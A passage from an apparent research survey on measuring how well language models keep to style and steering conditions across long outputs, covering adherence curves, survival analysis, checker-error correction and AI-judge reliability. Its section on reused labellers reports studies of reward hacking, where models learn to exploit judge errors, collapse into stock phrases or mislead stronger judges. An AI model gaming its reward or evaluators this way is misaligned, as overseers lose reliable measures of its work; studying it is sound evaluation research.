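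The slope of the curve gives the average change per window. If adherence falls steadily from 0.95 in window 1 to 0.75 in window 21, the slope is −0.01 per window, or −0.05 per 1,000 tokens with 200-token windows. A slope needs an interval around it, because an estimate near zero can reflect a lack of data. Across 530 brainstorming conversations, *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found a slope of −0.27 for adherence against the logarithm of total tokens, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.08. The paper concludes that context length doesn't explain the drift it observed, but the interval is also consistent with a substantial decline. The analysis also compares longer conversations with shorter ones, rather than the beginning of each conversation with its end.

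Windows from the same output aren't independent observations. If a story turns sarcastic halfway through, its last 50 windows may all fail for the same reason. The interval should therefore come from resampling whole outputs, or whole prompts if each prompt has several outputs. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *APIFlow-Bench* with repeated runs of the same software tasks. They estimated that treating the runs as independent would have made their intervals about half as wide as they should be. A comparison of steering techniques also needs many outputs, not just more windows from a few.

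The curve needs a baseline, just as a single score does. Stories often get more emotional towards the end whatever the condition, so an unconditioned curve for the same prompts shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. *ContextEcho* (2026) used a different control in a coding session of 1,242 turns. At 12 points in the session, it asked the model the same 25 questions and scored from 0 to 3 how far the answers kept to an assistant's usual manner. It also asked the questions after filler text of the same length. Answers after the real session scored lower at every point, by 0.72 on average, so length alone couldn't explain the change. Repeating the questions also keeps the subject matter constant, which isn't possible when scoring windows of ordinary text. However, this method scores only the model's answers to the questions, not the text it was writing in the session.

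*SPASM* (2026) also repeats questions, but it compares the meaning of each answer, represented as a list of numbers, with that of the answer the model gave before the conversation began. This method needs no checker for the particular condition, but it counts any change as drift, even one towards better adherence. The paper adds up the distances as the area under the drift curve, so a small constant shift and a sudden collapse near the end can produce the same total.

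### Time to the first violation

For some conditions, a single violation counts as failure. A support bot that reveals a customer's home address in one window has failed, even if it complied in the other 99. The natural measure for these conditions is the time to the first violation.

Finding the first failure from graded scores requires a threshold. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows each conversation for up to ten turns and counts it as failed at the first turn that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. If a conversation is still safe at the end, we know only that any failure would have come later. Medical researchers call such cases right-censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a study. Leaving these conversations out would make the model look worse than it is.

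The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Let $m_j$ be the number of outputs that reach window $j$ without an earlier violation, and $v_j$ the number that have their first violation there. The estimated chance of getting through window $k$ without a violation is

$$\hat S(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{v_j}{m_j}\right).$$

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs break the condition in window 1. Another 30 end there without a violation, and 6 of the remaining 60 break the condition in window 2. The estimated probability of following the condition through both windows is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. Counting the 84 outputs without a violation would give 84%, but this treats the 30 outputs that ended early as if they had followed the condition in window 2.

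The fraction $v_j/m_j$ is the hazard, the risk of a first violation in a window given that none has happened yet. It is a better guide to drift than the survival curve, which can never rise and so falls even when violations are no more likely late in the text than early on. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used hazards for this reason in a 400-step bookkeeping task. The model's risk of mishandling a repeated record was 0.0019 per step in the first half and 0.011 in the second. Some of that rise came from the task itself, since only the second half could contain records last seen 300 steps earlier.

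To compare techniques, a tester can model the hazard directly. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave models a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Their model of the risk that run $i$ gives in at step $t$ was

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta.$$

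Here $\alpha_t$ describes how the risk changes over time, $X_i$ describes the experimental conditions, and $\beta$ measures their effects. In a steering benchmark, $X_i$ could record the technique used. This version assumes that each factor multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount at every step. Showing that one technique wears off faster than another would require letting the technique's effect vary with $t$.

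Bogdanov and colleagues also report an area under the survival curve of 16.47, which is the average number of steps before a run fails, up to the limit of 20. Unlike a median, this average can be calculated even when most runs never fail.

### What an average hides

Suppose each window independently has a 1% chance of a violation. Average adherence is 99% and the adherence curve is flat, but the chance that a 100-window output has no violations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same calculation to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and shows that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 69.

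Independence does a lot of work in that calculation. The same 99% average is compatible with almost any share of clean outputs, depending on where the violations fall:

| Where the bad windows fall, in 100-window outputs | Average adherence | Outputs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| One in every output | 99% | 0% |
| At random, independently | 99% | 37% |
| Ten in a row, in one output out of ten | 99% | 90% |
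| All 100 windows of one output in a hundred | 99% | 99% |

Real systems can do better or worse than independence predicts. Wan and colleagues tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks on their own, so independence predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the grading didn't check every intermediate step. Successes probably also cluster, since an agent that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the rest. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B did worse than independence predicted on long tasks, succeeding 22.2% of the time instead of 33.0%.

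Clustering also changes how to interpret a violation. The first violation may be the start of a collapse if violations come in long runs, but it is little help in predicting the rest of the text if they are isolated and the model recovers by itself. A benchmark should therefore report how often a bad window is followed by a good one. A single summary score could use a weighted average of the mean score and the worst turn's score, as SaFeR-Steer's training reward does, so that many good turns don't hide a terrible one.

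A mixture of easy and hard prompts can also distort the hazard. If half the outputs have a constant 20% risk of violation per window and the other half a constant 1%, the combined hazard falls from 10.5% in window 1 to 3.4% by window 10, because most of the high-risk outputs have already failed. The model would wrongly seem to adhere better as the text gets longer.

This problem has come up in studies of AI agents. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested a constant hazard as a baseline, and later analyses interpreted the data as showing that the hazard falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish such a fall, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve. Running each prompt several times helps distinguish the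 two explanations because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular prompts.

Measuring drift by comparing short outputs with long ones can mislead, because the first window of a long text may already be worse than the same window of a short one. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, with the first 24 steps identical in a short and a long version of each problem. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A fair adherence curve should therefore keep the task and the requested length fixed.

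### Outputs that end early

Language models often stop well before the requested length. In *LongWeave* (2025), Qwen-long averaged about 1,734 tokens when the target was 8,000. Scores for late windows therefore come only from the outputs long enough to reach them, which may not be typical.

Suppose half the outputs score 0.6 in every window and stop after window 5, while the other half score 1.0 and continue to window 10. The adherence curve stays at 0.8 for five windows and then jumps to 1.0, although no output improved. If the shorter outputs had been the better ones, the curve would have fallen to 0.6 instead. Publishing $n_k$ beside the curve shows where outputs drop out, and a second curve for only the outputs that reach the final window shows whether the trend remains without the shorter ones.

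The Kaplan–Meier estimate handles early endings correctly only if they are unrelated to the risk of a violation. That assumption is doubtful for text, because a model that has started to repeat itself may be more likely both to stop and to break the condition. Blocking the model's end-of-text token avoids missing windows, but the tester is then scoring text the model wouldn't have written. Counting early stopping as a separate outcome is safer.

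### Letting the model continue its own text

Drift should be tested on text the model generates itself. Checking its predictions at each position in a finished reference text is quicker, and is how models normally train, but it is the wrong test for drift. A formal reference text gives the model thousands of words of formal writing to predict from, which helps it stay formal. If the model would have slipped at word 500, the reference word replaces the slip, so it can't affect word 501.

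porby's post, *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, includes a short program for a related test, which looks for hidden goals by giving the model the first half of a text and letting it write the second. At each step, the program feeds back the tokens the model has already generated. An adherence test needs the same loop.

In Serval's bookkeeping task, the model had to write a counter one higher at every step, with its own earlier answers always kept in its context. Without intervention, Qwen3-8B made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's earlier answers so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct value came before each message, all 20 runs returned to it, typically within one step. A test that supplied the correct history at every step would not have shown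 that the error persisted without reminders.

Reference texts can still help show why adherence falls along a text. If adherence declines when the model continues its own text but not when it continues a reference text of the same length, the model's earlier lapses are probably the cause. If it declines in both cases, distance from the condition is a likelier cause.

### Properties that windows can't capture

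An accurate checker can score toxicity and formality from a single window of text, but it needs the earlier text to score consistency. Serval's model, for example, had to recognize records it had last seen up to 300 steps earlier, and a checker that saw only the current step couldn't tell whether it had done so. Nor could a checker that saw only one passage of a novel tell that a character's eyes had changed colour. A checker can still score consistency by position if it sees everything written up to that point, although this gets harder as the text grows.

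Other properties belong only to the finished text. Total length is the simplest, and *Length Value Model* (2026) scores it as the relative deviation,

$$\frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{requested}}}{L_{\text{requested}}}.$$

A 400-token text written for a 500-token request scores −0.2 on length, and that score applies to the whole text, not to any single window. Overall structure also has to be scored on the whole text, because a report can have a good paragraph in every window and still repeat its argument, leave out the conclusion or put the sections in the wrong order.

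Step-by-step scores can miss many runs that fail overall. Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs on chains of 20 tasks, excluding chains that no model had ever passed. In 169 of these runs, the agent passed every check on the work itself and failed only because its final answer was wrong or incomplete. Step-by-step scores would have counted all 169 as successes. Nearly all of them came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

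## Can the feedback that trained a model also check its output?

Every point on an adherence curve comes from a checker, and porby suggested reusing whatever labelled the training data. This is a good way to test whether a model follows its labels, but it is weaker evidence that the text has the property people wanted, and it can favour one steering technique over another.

### Turning a labeller into a checker

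Rule-based labellers are the easiest to reuse. Korbak and colleagues' style checker, for example, works on generated code just as it did on the training code. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* describes "data fountains", programs that produce unlimited arithmetic problems, proofs or simulations whose answers a computer can verify. The verifier that labelled those examples can later check the model's answers.

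A classifier such as Detoxify returns a probability, so the tester also has to reuse the cut-off that separated "good" sentences from "bad" ones during training. A looser cut-off would test a condition the model never learned. The adherence of a window is then the share of its sentences that meet the original cut-off.

SteerLM's attribute predictor, which works like a reward model, scores each response on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The tester can run it on new responses and compare its scores with the ones the user requested. But the predictor was trained on complete responses, so it may score a window from the middle of an essay as if it were a whole response missing its beginning and end.

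With an AI judge, the tester needs to keep the prompt, rubric and model version the same, since changing any of them can change what the score means. Human raters can reuse their written guidelines, but each new rating still costs money.

Reusing an automatic labeller takes little effort and no new annotation, which matters when a benchmark has thousands of outputs with dozens of windows each. It also keeps the definition of the property the same in training and evaluation. Suppose a labeller treats contractions as the mark of informal writing. A model trained on its labels might write chatty text without contractions when asked for formality. An outside judge would conclude that the model had ignored the "formal" token. The original labeller would score the text as formal, which would show that the model had followed the token and that the label was the problem. Cui and colleagues' "high"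 label for code, which led to longer programs and more import errors, needed this kind of diagnosis.

### Inherited mistakes

The same example shows the problem with relying on the original labeller alone. If a model learns the labeller's mistakes, the labeller will approve of them. A high score then shows that the model and the labeller agree, but not necessarily that the text is formal.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A simpler version with a single error term shows how much a model can inherit. Let a labeller's score be $S = X + Z$, where $X$ is the property and $Z$ is the error. If the two are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then texts with score $s$ have an average true value of

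$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When formality and the error in its score vary equally, texts that score 2 average 1 point of real formality and 1 point of error. A model trained to imitate those texts will produce about 1 point of formality when a user asks for 2.

The original labeller will reveal the shortfall if the labelling errors were random, such as a tired rater's slips. The model can't reproduce those errors, so its new outputs will score about 1. But if something in the text caused the errors, such as long sentences that the labeller mistakes for formality, the model can learn to write long sentences. Its outputs will then score about 2, which hides the shortfall.

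Korbak and colleagues' toxicity result has this weakness because they used Detoxify both to label the training text and to score the samples. The thirteenfold drop is probably a real improvement, but its size is specific to Detoxify. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by relying mainly on GPT-4 and human volunteers, not their own attribute predictor, to judge the model they had trained with SteerLM.

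Using the same labeller for training and evaluation can also make a comparison of techniques unfair. If the labeller tends to rate long sentences as more formal, a model trained on its labels can learn that bias and score higher than a prompted model, which learned formality from its general training data. A model trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the labeller's score could have an even larger advantage.

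### Exploited mistakes

porby expected labelling errors to do less harm in conditioning than in reinforcement learning. Conditional training imitates the labelled examples, mistakes included, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the highest score.

Research on reinforcement learning supports the idea that the search makes errors dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, mostly for tasks with right answers. In some of these studies, random errors did little damage. One model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Errors that a model could learn to trigger did much more damage. In one run, the AI judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning, and 94% of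 the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

Conditioning tokens don't remove this risk if the developer also selects outputs by score. Generating ten responses and keeping the one the checker rates highest is a search for high scores, even though the model's weights don't change. Optimising prompts for a score carries the same risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser whose prompts were scored by a judge that gave extra credit for certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every answer began with a boilerplate preamble full of those keywords.

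In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such a search can go before it makes responses worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

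They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ estimated separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

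### The same pattern in 2026

Newer judges have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers against a list of criteria for each question. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the model's answers to a separate medical test. The two scores rose together at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

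Yang and colleagues point out that a difference in strictness can't explain this, because the scores from a judge that is always 40 points harsher would still rise when the other judge's scores did. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the model changed, which would be harder to rule out. But the model's answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which fits the explanation that it was learning tricks. Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it.

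Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judge's decisions on individual criteria with those of a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

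The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. A stronger judge also couldn't make up for what the criteria left out. After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and concise. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. Reusing the criteria has the advantage of giving training and evaluation the same definition, but it can also make both miss the same problems.

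These studies show why a benchmark that includes RLHF or prompt optimisation can't rely on the score those methods were optimising. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls such a score "guaranteed to rise" during training and uninformative by itself. The studies all trained models to maximise a score, so they don't show how severe the problem would be for conditional training.

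### Getting a second opinion

A tester can add a held-out checker that played no part in training the model or selecting its outputs. The original labeller shows whether the model follows its label, and the held-out checker gives evidence about the property itself. If the original labeller's scores stay flat over the length of the text while the held-out checker's scores fall, the model may be writing text that scores well only on the original labeller, or one of the checkers may be less accurate late in the text. People then need to read some of the windows where the checkers disagree.

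A language model from another company may not be independent enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

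$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

People disagreed about many of these items, so the correlation may be lower for a clearer property such as politeness. Even so, a checker that works differently is safer than another language model. For formality, that might be a count of slang and contractions, or a small group of readers. Such a count has plenty of faults, but they are unlikely to be the same as an AI judge's.

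A held-out checker can also fail if the tricks the model learned in training happen to work on it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a relatively weak model, with enough training, could learn to mislead stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

Human audits are therefore hard to avoid. Auditors should read a random sample of windows without knowing which technique produced them or where in the text they came from, since a reader who expects drift may find it. The sample also has to exclude any text used to tune the judge. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Human graders also disagree with one another. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human graders about as well as human graders match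 one another on similar tests, so more accurate judges might not have matched the human graders much better.

Freezing a checker means fixing its version, prompt and cut-off before the test. Otherwise, if the provider updates the checker halfway through a benchmark, the techniques tested later face a different standard. Freezing doesn't correct the checker's mistakes, though. A frozen checker is also easier to exploit if anyone optimises against it, so the checker should be frozen for measurement but not used in training.

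### What checker errors do to a drift estimate

Even a checker that nobody has exploited will make mistakes, and these affect the measured drift. For a pass-or-fail condition, sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that the checker passes a window that follows the condition, and specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it fails one that doesn't. If the true adherence at window $k$ is $A(k)$, the checker will on average report

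$$p(k) = q_1 A(k) + (1-q_0)\bigl(1-A(k)\bigr).$$

A checker with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would report 87.5% adherence when the true figure is 90%, and 57.5% when it is 50%, so a 40-point drop would look like a 30-point one. The checker understates true adherence when it is above 80% and overstates it when it is below. A text that never followed the condition would still score 20%.

The size of the distortion depends on Youden's J, $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, which is 0.75 here. As long as the error rates stay constant, the reported drift is $J$ times the true drift, so the checker makes drift look smaller but can't show drift where there is none.

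Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat A(k) = \frac{\hat p(k) + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this correction turns 87.5% back into 90% and 57.5% into 50%. The error rates have to come from windows that people have labelled, and any uncertainty in them makes the result uncertain too. With 100 labelled windows that follow the condition and 100 that don't, the 95% interval for the 40-point fall would run from about 35 to 45 points, however many outputs the checker scored.

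Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. However, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimates better than estimates made directly from the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge was accurate enough. A judge can help more in drift studies, because one set of labelled windows can correct every point on the curve, provided the judge's error rates are the same at every position.

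That condition could easily fail, because late windows may contain more dialogue, more repetition or subtler violations. The table shows what happens to the example if the checker's error rates change between the first window and the last but the tester keeps using the original rates.

| Change in the checker by the last window | True adherence | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 50% | 87.5% → 57.5% | 90% → 50% |
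| Sensitivity falls to 75% | 90% → 90% | 87.5% → 69.5% | 90% → 66% |
| Specificity falls to 20% | 90% → 50% | 87.5% → 87.5% | 90% → 90% |

In the second row, the correction makes a false drift look larger. In the third, a serious loss of adherence disappears. A specificity of 20% is plausible, since Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked became stronger. They recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The equivalent for drift is to have people label windows from the beginning, middle and end of the texts and calculate the error rates separately for each position.

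The checker's error rates may also differ between steering techniques. Suppose two techniques both lose 40 points of adherence, but $J$ is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second because the checker makes more errors on the second technique's style. The first will appear to lose 30 points and the second only 20.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case where this reversed the result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, meaning it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

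Using separate error rates for each model didn't fix the formula, because dividing by a $J$ near zero produced an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ did better. It starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's scores, giving those scores less weight when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference and its interval, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low. In a drift benchmark, that means reporting $J$ for each technique and each part of the text.

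### How reliable are AI judges on long texts?

Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,944 judging tasks with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, all with expert judgments for comparison. The paper tests eight judge set-ups with no extra help, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's answer, and with both.

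The judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. The comparison is loose because a judge had to match the experts' ties exactly and any task it failed to complete counted as wrong, so some scores were well below 50%. The judges are also older than the best models available in late 2026.

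These results probably understate how well adherence can be checked, because many of the tasks asked for a verdict on overall quality or insight, which is a broader question than whether a passage is formal. Explicit criteria helped in some cases. A rubric raised average agreement on one collection of research reports from 55% to 71%, but rubrics lowered agreement on the medical reviews.

Length alone didn't explain the judges' errors. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest on three of the six datasets, including a set of research reports and the reasoning tasks. On another set of reports, accuracy was highest in the second quarter, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge's error rate stays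 constant as texts get longer, or that it rises predictably.

When judges compared two texts, the order strongly affected which one they chose. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, it was 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Scoring one window at a time avoids this bias, but a benchmark that compares two techniques side by side needs to show the judge every pair in both orders.

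Some judges returned no usable verdict, either because the output, rubric and references together exceeded the judge's input limit or because the judge refused to assess material about criminal law. A drift study should report such cases separately. Leaving them out may remove the longest or most sensitive texts, and counting them as violations would attribute the judge's failures to the model.

Steering can cause another kind of error by changing features that influence the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 12 biases in 18 judges, seven of which gave only a numerical score, as reward models do. They took pairs of answers with a known human preference and added an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, a cheerful mood or a made-up citation. They counted a bias only if the judge had chosen correctly before the change, to separate bias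 from lack of knowledge. Both the score-only judges and the others had substantial biases.

Several of the features they tested, including length, emotional tone and assertiveness, are ones people control with conditioning tokens. If a "confident" token makes a judge give higher marks for correctness, a benchmark will record a benefit that doesn't exist. The tester can check for this by rewriting some answers in a more confident tone, without changing the facts, and seeing whether the correctness score changes.

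### Whole texts or windows?

Scoring whole texts lets the checker assess structure and consistency, but a long text can look thorough when it isn't. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software at length and gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

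Checking the output in fixed-length windows limits how much a polished opening or the output's total length can influence each verdict. Keeping the checker's input the same length also removes one reason for its error rate to change with position and makes context overflow unlikely. If the labeller worked on short units, as Detoxify did on Korbak and colleagues' sentences, windows let it score the same kind of text it labelled.

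The main drawback of checking text in separate windows is lost context. A rude line of dialogue may be part of a formal novel, but the checker can't tell if its window begins in the middle of the quotation. Showing it all the earlier text would solve that but bring back any errors that depend on length. A reasonable compromise is to show it the original request and a fixed amount of preceding text, and have it score only the new window. The first window has no preceding text, so its error rate may still differ from that of later windows.

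The tester can look for position effects without many human labels by planting test passages. The tester takes one paragraph that clearly follows the condition and another that clearly breaks it, inserts each one near the beginning and near the end of the same long texts, and scores them as usual. If the checker passes the bad paragraph more often near the end, it may be missing some of the drift in the real outputs.

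## Does adherence weaken as the text grows longer?

Adherence weakens with length in most tests, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half the score, and some of it isn't drift. Part of the confusion comes from treating three settings as one. In a single long output, the model gets one request and writes thousands of tokens, so nearly all the text between the condition and the latest word is its own. In a long conversation, it writes many shorter answers, separated by a user's messages. In a long agent session, it works on a task by running commands and editing files, and much of the accumulated text comes from its tools.

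The tests also use different kinds of instructions. A standing condition, such as "write formally", applies to every sentence, and conditioning tokens normally set conditions of this kind. An instruction to mention a lighthouse in section 37 applies only to that section. A model can fail it by miscounting sections or stopping at section 12, even if it followed every other instruction.

### One long output

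The worst failures occur on VOLTBench, the benchmark in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. Models must write documents of 5 to 500 sections, including stories, diaries and libraries of Python functions. In one test, certain sections had to start with a given letter, contain a given keyword and follow a given theme, requirements the researchers could check automatically. The 500-section version had 100 such sections, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B got fewer right in the 500-section task than in the 200-section one.

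The models probably missed many of these requirements because they never wrote the relevant sections. In a simpler task with 100 sections and a target of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections, DeepSeek-V3 about 21, and LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long outputs, 45. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections and 176 words. Some outputs ended early with remarks such as "I hope these sections are helpful", while others skipped from the first few sections to the last. The researchers attribute the early endings to the context overflowing and losing the prompt. That seems unlikely here, since eight of the nine models averaged under 2,000 words.

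A simple intervention supports the view that stopping early was a large part of the problem. It blocked the end-of-text token until the last section and made the next section's heading more probable once the current section was long enough. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B's average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, and an AI judge's rating of its stories stayed at 86.7%. That rating measures story quality, so it doesn't show whether a particular tone or style would have lasted for 15,000 words.

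*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes similar results from LongGenBench, an earlier benchmark that set requirements for particular places in outputs of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Models began to deviate noticeably after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements in its 16,000-token outputs, and about 45% of long outputs degenerated into repetition.

*LongWeave* covers shorter outputs but more models. It tested 23 models on seven tasks, with target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and 200 examples per task at each length. Every model's average score was lower at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000. The table gives the scores, out of 100, and the average number of tokens that five of the models actually wrote.

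| Model | Score, 1,000-token target | Score, 8,000-token target | Tokens written, 1,000-token target | Tokens written, 8,000-token target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 42.3 | 559 | 1,558 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 30.7 | 1,057 | 2,948 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 35.8 | 700 | 2,385 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 25.0 | 650 | 948 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 27.2 | 670 | 3,635 |

GPT-4o's score more than halved, although its outputs grew by only about 300 tokens, so the extra length can hardly explain the drop. The 8,000-token tasks also required more work, such as more facts to include, more lines of code to repair or more steps to simulate, and most of it could not fit in a 948-token output. Some of the tasks also involve memory and counting, such as placing an entry at a given position in a long dictionary, and have little to do with conditions like formality.

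The news task comes closer. The model receives a topic, the Associated Press style rules and a list of facts with deliberate style errors, such as "7 apples" where the rules require "seven apples". It has to write an article that includes every fact in the correct style. The best model scored only 31.8, but this is an average over the four lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model followed the style rules less closely towards the end of an article.

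The news scores also depend heavily on the judge. Articles by Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.3 with the benchmark's usual judge, Qwen2.5-72B, but 10.4 with o3-mini and 28.9 with GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B itself had the best news score, which may be a coincidence but is a reason to use a second judge.

LongWeave's error analysis gives a rough estimate of how much of the problem is drift. GPT-5 labelled the failures in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B, and people checked the labels. Only 14.0% were "stepwise deviation", where the model followed its instructions less closely as the output went on. The most common type, at 30.4%, was doing the easy parts of a request and ignoring the harder ones. In 17.0% of cases, the model never finished its preliminary reasoning.

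Kutomanov's own experiment is a much cleaner test of a standing condition. GPT-4o mini received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another wherever it appeared. A program could score every replacement as right or wrong and record its position, which gave 642,430 results from 2,958 requests. The later a word came in the answer, the less likely it was to be replaced correctly. The statistical model estimated the effect of position separately from the effects of total length and number of rules, so the decline isn't just due to longer texts or more rules making the task harder.

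With up to about 37 rules, the model still made at least 95% of the replacements correctly. But this result comes from a single, fairly old model, and replacing words in a supplied text is very different from maintaining a tone throughout an essay.

Some standing conditions should be easier to maintain than others. If a model has to answer only in French, each French sentence it writes makes the next one more likely to be in French. A condition such as "never mention prices" isn't reinforced in this way, because text without prices doesn't show that prices are forbidden.

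### Long conversations

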